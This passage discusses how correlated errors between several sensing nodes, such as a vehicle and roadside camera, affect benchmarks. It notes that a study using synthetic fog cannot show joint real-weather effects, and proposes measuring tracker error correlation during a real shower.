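With several nodes, it matters how often their errors coincide. Wang and colleagues used real recordings from a vehicle and a roadside camera, but their fog was synthetic, so the result doesn't show how real fog affects both views together. In the courtyard, the builder can run a separate tracker on each node during a real shower and calculate the correlation between their errors. If the simulated shower gives a correlation near zero and the real one gives 0.5, the benchmark overstates the benefit of three nodes, even if it predicts each node's error correctly.
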